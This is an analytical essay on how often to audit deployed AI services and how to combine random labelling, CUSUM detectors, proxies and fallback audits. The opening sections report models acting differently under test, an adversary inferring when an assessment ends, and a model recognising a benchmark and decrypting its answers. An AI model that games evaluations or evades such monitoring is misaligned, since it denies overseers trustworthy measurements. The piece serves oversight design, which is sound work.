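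In a simulated banking service, Singh's monitor cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run of 24 planned tasks. It raised no false alarms in 48 runs without attacks. But it stopped most of the attacked runs early, which cut the average number of tasks from 24 to 12.2. At the original rate, 12.2 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so most of the improvement came from completing fewer tasks. For a real service, permanently shutting down after an alarm could be more expensive than an audit.

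The guarantee requires a reliable label for every task. If experts label a random 1% of conversations, each extra violation in their sample represents about 100 in the service. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm below the accepted rate. If the normal rate is 1% and an operator accepts 1.5% to avoid false alarms, an attacker can add 50 violations a day indefinitely.

### Making checks harder to recognise

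Labelling a random sample of finished conversations avoids both test-like prompts and the predictable end of an assessment. Reviewers can choose the sample after the conversations end, so neither the model nor an attacker can tell which ones will be labelled. The service must treat these conversations exactly like the others, because logging them differently or adding instructions while they are in progress may reveal which ones are in the sample.

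Hiding the timing of an assessment is less reliable, because an adversary can infer a good deal about it even from unreliable clues. In another experiment by Singh, a language model played the adversary and didn't know when the assessment ended. Before each task, it received a clue that was right 80% of the time. On average, it put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the clues were coin flips, the averages were 14% and 49%. The informative clues raised the number of violations that Singh verified from 1.41 to 2.07 per run, but the difference was no longer clear when Singh counted missing outcomes in the least favourable way.

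An operator can make tests before release more realistic by replaying real requests on the new version. Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved differently in artificial tests than in comparable real use, which indirectly supports this approach, but they did not show that replay removes the difference. Replaying a chatbot question is easy, but replaying an agent's task means recreating the files, tools and websites it used, and a flaw in the copy could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Old requests also can't cover new uses or attacks.

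Probes also need regular replacement. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a public web-search benchmark leaked through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Keeping probes secret would slow such leaks, but a new set may be harder than the old one and make an unchanged model look worse. The operator can correct for this by running both sets on the same model version before retiring the old one.

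Log-probability tracking doesn't test behaviour, so it is less vulnerable to test awareness, but it also can't show whether a new version behaves worse in real use than in tests. An operator could estimate the difference by comparing the violation rate on probes with the rate on labelled traffic for the same kind of request. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track a similar gap.

Outside auditors need access to real traffic to make this comparison. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is insufficient, partly because of test awareness, and calls for outside assessors with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is part of OpenAI's pilot of such assessments. Still, assessors with standing access could sample conversations at times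 the developer doesn't choose, which an auditor with only API access can't do.

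## How would one combine these methods into an audit schedule?

An assessor with full access to a service still has to choose a date for the next full audit. A simple cost calculation gives a starting point. Suppose an audit costs C dollars, harmful changes arrive at an average rate of r per day, and each day that a change goes undetected costs H dollars. An operator who audits every T days pays C/T a day for audits. A change that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the next audit, so undetected changes cost rHT/2 a day:

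cost per day ≈ C/T + rHT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2C/(rH))

Suppose a repeat audit costs $200,000, which is below Brundage and colleagues' range for a limited audit because the auditors can reuse earlier work. With two harmful changes a year and H = $50,000, the best interval between audits is about 38 days. The operator then spends $1.9 million a year on audits and loses another $1.9 million to undetected changes. At $450,000 per audit, the best interval is 57 days.

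Moderate errors in these inputs add little to the total cost. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs 25% more, and an operator would have to misjudge H by a factor of four to choose one. Large errors are expensive, though. Auditing every six months would bring the total cost to $9.5 million a year, nearly all of it from undetected harm.

One can also use the formula to infer the daily harm implied by an existing audit schedule. A company that expects two harmful changes a year and audits every six months is acting as if an undetected change did about $2,200 of harm a day, and a regulator could ask whether the company believes that figure.

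### Proxies, false alarms and missed problems

Suppose a proxy immediately catches three quarters of harmful changes. The scheduled audits then have to find only the remaining quarter, but the best interval varies with the inverse square root of that share, so it just doubles, to 76 days. To make the interval ten times its original length, the proxy would have to catch 99% of harmful changes.

The proxy cuts the yearly cost from $3.8 million to $1.9 million, before counting the audits that its alarms trigger. It catches 1.5 changes per year, and auditing after each one costs a total of $300,000 a year. The remaining saving of $1.6 million would pay for about eight false alarms a year if each one led to an audit.

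Audits can also miss problems. If each audit has an independent chance m of missing a harmful change, some changes survive several audits, and the best interval shrinks to

T = √(2C/(rH)) · √((1 − m)/(1 + m))

In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) derived this correction for machines. With m = 20%, it shortens the 38 days to 31. They also found that if inspections can miss failures, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because a new machine is known to work, while one that has passed an inspection may already have failed.

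The correction assumes that a second audit might find what the first one missed. If the audit has no test for a problem, every repetition will miss it. Repeating OpenAI's release tests, for example, would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. If the audit has no test for 20% of harmful changes, auditing is less useful, and the best interval grows to 43 days. The same miss rate can therefore justify more audits or fewer, depending on its cause. An operator who suspects that tests are missing should spend the money on new tests rather than more frequent audits.

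An audit may also report a problem that doesn't exist. If this happens in 10% of audits and each needless rollback costs $1 million, an audit effectively costs $300,000, and the best interval between audits is 47 days.

How long an audit takes matters as much as when it is done. If results arrive four weeks after an audit starts, every harmful change lasts four weeks longer, which costs $2.8 million a year regardless of the interval between audits. Finishing in two weeks would halve that cost. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that take time and can give wrong results.

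### Inspection models in reliability engineering

Engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s. In the standard model, developed by Barlow, Proschan and colleagues, a machine fails at a random time and only an inspection reveals the failure. Nakagawa's textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives the examples of a standby generator and a stored missile. If failures are equally likely at any time, the model's exact equation is

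e^(rT) − (1 + rT) = rC/H

With the numbers above, it gives 37 days, so the square-root formula is a good approximation. According to the chapter, the formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock.

Harmful changes may be more common in some months than others. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* uses an inspection rate that varies over time. When the harm per day is constant, the inspection rate is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If harmful changes were four times as frequent during a busy release period, the operator would audit twice as often, about every 19 days.

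Some failures eventually become apparent without an audit. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies machines that show symptoms some time after they fail. Suppose user complaints exposed every harmful change to a model after s days, at no cost to the operator. Scheduled audits would then be worthwhile only if s were longer than √(2C/(rH)), here 38 days. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery took about three days to expose it, and complaints about Anthropic's first infrastructure bug in 2025 took about three weeks to prompt an investigation. By this calculation, an operator should schedule audits to catch harms that nobody reports, rather than problems like these.

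### Shiryaev's stopping problem

A fixed interval ignores everything the operator learns between audits. In 1963, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev posed a version of the problem that uses it, as Bayraktar and Kravitz (2012), in *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations*, recount. The observer knows how often changes happen on average and tracks the probability p that one has already happened. The aim is to minimise

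chance of a false alarm + c · expected delay

where c sets the price of delay. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise an alarm when p reaches a fixed threshold. For a service with daily labels, p changes in two ways:

1. Each day, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, where ρ is the chance of a change that day.
2. Each label multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by f₁(x)/f₀(x), the ratio whose logarithm CUSUM adds up.

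As ρ shrinks towards zero, the odds, suitably scaled, become the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains.

Scheduled and triggered audits can both be expressed as thresholds on p, the probability of an undetected change. With two harmful changes a year and no labels, p reaches 19% after 38 days, so auditing every 38 days is equivalent to auditing whenever p reaches 19%. Suppose instead that the illustrative service labels 100 conversations a day to look for a doubling of its 1% violation rate. If the labels contain one violation a day, p settles at about 1.5%. From there, a single day with four violations raises p to about 11%, and a single day with five raises it to 20%.

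The labels lower p only for changes that would show up in ordinary traffic. If an update makes a model more useful to the rare expert who wants to build a weapon, 100 random conversations a day provide almost no evidence of it. The operator needs a separate probability for such changes, and that probability keeps rising over time even if the labels show no change. The schedule therefore needs a maximum interval between audits as well as a trigger.

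The later paper *A quickest detection problem with an observation cost* (Dalang and Shiryaev, 2015) adds a penalty for every moment of observation. The best policy sets two thresholds for the observer's suspicion that a change has occurred. The observer doesn't look below the lower threshold, watches between the two, and declares a change at the upper one. If the penalty is too high, it is best never to look and to declare a change once enough time has passed. Watching between the thresholds resembles an operator buying a burst of labels when suspicion is high enough to justify the expense but too low to justify an audit.

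*Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (Bayraktar, Ekström and Guo, 2020) assigns a fixed cost to each look, which is closer to how audits work. It proves that the best date for the next look depends only on the current probability of a change. In its numerical examples, a higher probability brought the next look forward, but the paper does not prove that this always happens. In both this model and Bayraktar and Kravitz's, the observer learns nothing between looks, so the next date can be set right after each look. An operator who collects labels every day does learn between looks, and should adjust the date as the labels come in.

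A simple rule for scheduling audits may work nearly as well as the optimal plan. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single structural component, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the probability of failure reaches a set threshold costs about as much as following the optimal plan. But that comparison used a model of how the structure deteriorates.

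### Inputs nobody can estimate well

The operator knows the price of an audit. For severe, rare harms, nobody has good estimates of the other inputs.

- **How often harmful changes happen.** If a service has had no severe change in two years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 a year or as low as one a century. The best interval differs by a factor of 12 between these rates.
- **The cost of each day.** Suppose an undetected change could lead to a $10 billion catastrophe. If the chance is one in a million per day, H is $10,000 and the best interval is 85 days. If it is one in 10,000, H is $1 million and the best interval is under nine days, which is shorter than the audit.
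- **What audits and proxies miss.** Measuring this takes many models known to be dangerous, and developers have very few.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly and stops when an audit finds the problem. A catastrophe may take a single day, and a later audit can't undo it. This is a reason to spend more of the money on audits before release.

Instead of putting a price on harm, an operator can choose how much undetected failure to tolerate. A 1996 report for the US Federal Railroad Administration sets inspection intervals so that, at a chosen confidence level, no more than a set percentage of units in service have failed. For an AI service, the equivalent is the share of time it runs with an undetected harmful change. With two harmful changes a year, keeping this share to 5% requires an audit about every 19 days. Auditing every 38 days raises the share to about 10%, and auditing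 every six months raises it to 37%. The operator still has to guess how often harmful changes occur. Keller also offers a schedule designed to limit the worst-case cost when the failure probability is unknown.

### A combined schedule

The following schedule is for the illustrative service:

```
WHEN AN AUDIT ENDS
    save the violation rate, the judge's anchor scores and
        the model's log-probabilities as the baseline
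    latest_date = today + 76 days

BEFORE A DELIBERATE CHANGE
    send the same requests to the old and new versions
    if the change affects weights, tools or safeguards,
        or the new replies look less safe:
        audit before release

EVERY DAY
    label 100 random conversations and update the CUSUM
    rescore some anchors; if the judge has changed, recalibrate it
    check the proxies against the baseline

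    if a proxy or the CUSUM raises an alarm:
        label a burst of 2,000 new random conversations
        if 29 or more contain violations, or if any contains
            a severe kind of violation absent from the baseline:
            roll back or tighten safeguards, then audit
        otherwise:
            record a false alarm and restart the CUSUM

    if the model has changed and nobody can explain why:
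        audit
    if today = latest_date:
        audit
```

The daily labels stay random and their number stays constant, so a failing proxy can't reduce them. The burst filters the alarms before an audit. At a steady 1% violation rate, 2,000 conversations contain 29 or more violations about 3% of the time. At 2%, the figure is about 97%. If there were two false alarms a month and each led directly to an audit, the audits would cost $4.8 million a year. With the burst in between, they would cost about $165,000. If a strong judge does the labelling, the burst costs about $3 for 2,000 conversations at the prices Li used.

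The 76-day limit is based on the assumption that the labels and proxies catch three quarters of harmful changes. If they take a week to catch each one, the schedule costs about $2.9 million a year in audits and harm, compared with $3.8 million for an audit every 38 days. If they catch only a quarter, the limit should be 44 days, and the schedule saves almost nothing. Neither dollar figure includes the cost of expert labels or audits before release.

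Audits before release could replace many of the audits triggered by the time limit. A service updated as often as "deepseek-chat" would have an audit about every 58 days, at a cost of nearly $1.3 million a year. It would reach the 76-day limit only when releases were unusually far apart. The operator can't afford a full audit for every edit to the system prompt, so small changes get only the side-by-side comparison unless it reveals a problem.

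### Drift2Act, a working controller

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested a system with a similar structure, called Drift2Act. It manages a classifier whose inputs change over time:

1. Unlabelled signals, such as shifts in the model's internal representations and its uncertainty, feed an estimate of which kind of drift is under way: none, covariate, concept or a change in one subgroup.
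2. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent items. It takes 8 in quiet periods, 32 when the signals look suspicious or the error rate is near the limit, and 64 when it can't show that the error rate is acceptable.
3. From these labels, it computes an upper bound on the current error rate, called a certificate, that stays valid under constant checking.
4. If the bound is at or below 20%, the controller chooses among cheap actions such as recalibration. If the bound is higher, it passes uncertain items to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

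A label costs 0.05 units, a rollback 1.5 and retraining 12. After a rollback or retraining, the controller must wait before repeating that action.

Lamaakal and colleagues ran the controller on tissue images from different hospitals, on drawings and photographs of objects, on artificially altered images and on Amazon reviews. This table covers the tissue images and the reviews. A step is unsafe if its error rate is above 20%.

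| Method | Cost, images | Unsafe steps, images | Recovery time in steps, images | Cost, reviews | Unsafe steps, reviews | Recovery time in steps, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without any response | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 3.0 | 41 | 180 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 38.0 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 17.9 | 6 | 88 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 23.5 | 0 | 60 |

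Taken at face value, the results favour checking suspicions with labels before choosing an expensive response. On the images, Drift2Act cost about 40% less than scheduled retraining and had no unsafe steps. When it labelled at a fixed rate, it had two unsafe steps and took 76 steps to recover. The alarm-only method never acts on its alarms, so its poor results are weak evidence of how an alarm that triggers an audit would perform.

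However, Drift2Act's published figures are inconsistent. The paper counts every step between the start of a drift and recovery as unsafe, so a recovery time of 62 steps is incompatible with zero unsafe steps. The certificate's formula also adds about 30 percentage points to the error rate measured on 64 labels, the largest sample the settings allow, so even a sample with no errors could not show that the rate is below 20%. Either the experiments used different settings or the paper leaves something out, so Drift2Act is better evidence that such a controller can be built than of how well it works.

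Drift2Act also differs greatly from a language-model audit, because its classifiers have clear right answers and are allowed an error rate of up to 20%. With the same formula, showing that a service with a 1% violation rate is below a 2% limit would take about 136,000 labels, or almost four years at 100 labels a day. A betting test suits rare violations much better. In Drift2Act, retraining costs as much as 240 labels and may repair the model, whereas an audit costs far more and only describes the problem.

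### Three changes under three schedules

The table compares the combined schedule with a pure clock and a pure trigger, which starts an audit whenever a proxy raises an alarm. The times are approximate and are measured to the start of an audit or, for the combined schedule, to the burst.

| Change | Audit every 38 days | Audit on any proxy alarm | Combined schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent weight update | 19 days on average | About a day, even if the update is harmless | About a day |
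| New attack that the small judge misses | 19 days on average, but the audit may miss the attack | Never | About a week if violations double |
| Slow change in users | Day 38, but the audit may find nothing until day 76 or later | Possibly never | About day 70 |

Suppose the service runs on another company's model, and that company updates the weights without notice. If the API returns log-probabilities, hourly checks of them can reveal the change in about a day. Under the pure trigger, the operator then runs an audit whether or not the update did any harm. Under the combined schedule, the operator first labels a burst of conversations and asks the provider for an explanation. If violations have doubled, the operator can switch models the same day. If the burst shows no problem and the provider won't explain, the schedule still requires an audit, because 2,000 ordinary conversations can't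 rule out a backdoor or a new dangerous capability.

**A new attack on an unchanged model** changes neither the log-probabilities nor the judge's flags, so a schedule that audits only when they change never starts an audit. A scheduled audit catches the attack only if the auditors think of it. In the combined schedule, the CUSUM on random labels detects a doubling in about a week. Its threshold can be low enough to allow one false alarm every 100 days, because a false alarm leads only to a burst.

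A rare attack takes longer to detect. If five of the 10,000 conversations each day produce working malware, experts who label 100 conversations a day will see the first case after about 20 days. By then about 100 such conversations will have occurred, but the overall violation rate will barely have changed, so the operator has to treat a single severe case as an alarm.

**A slow change in users.** Suppose new users gradually raise the violation rate from 1% to 2% over 100 days. A scheduled audit can detect this only if the auditors sample real traffic, because the model would answer their own prompts as before. If they label 2,000 random conversations and use the same limit of 29 violations, they have about a 40% chance of detecting the rise on day 38 and an 87% chance on day 76. A proxy that compares each week with the week before may never detect the rise.

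The CUSUM does not signal until about day 70, so in this case the combined schedule triggers an audit only slightly sooner than its 76-day limit would. The CUSUM detects the change only because the operator compares new labels with the rate at the last audit rather than with a more recent baseline.
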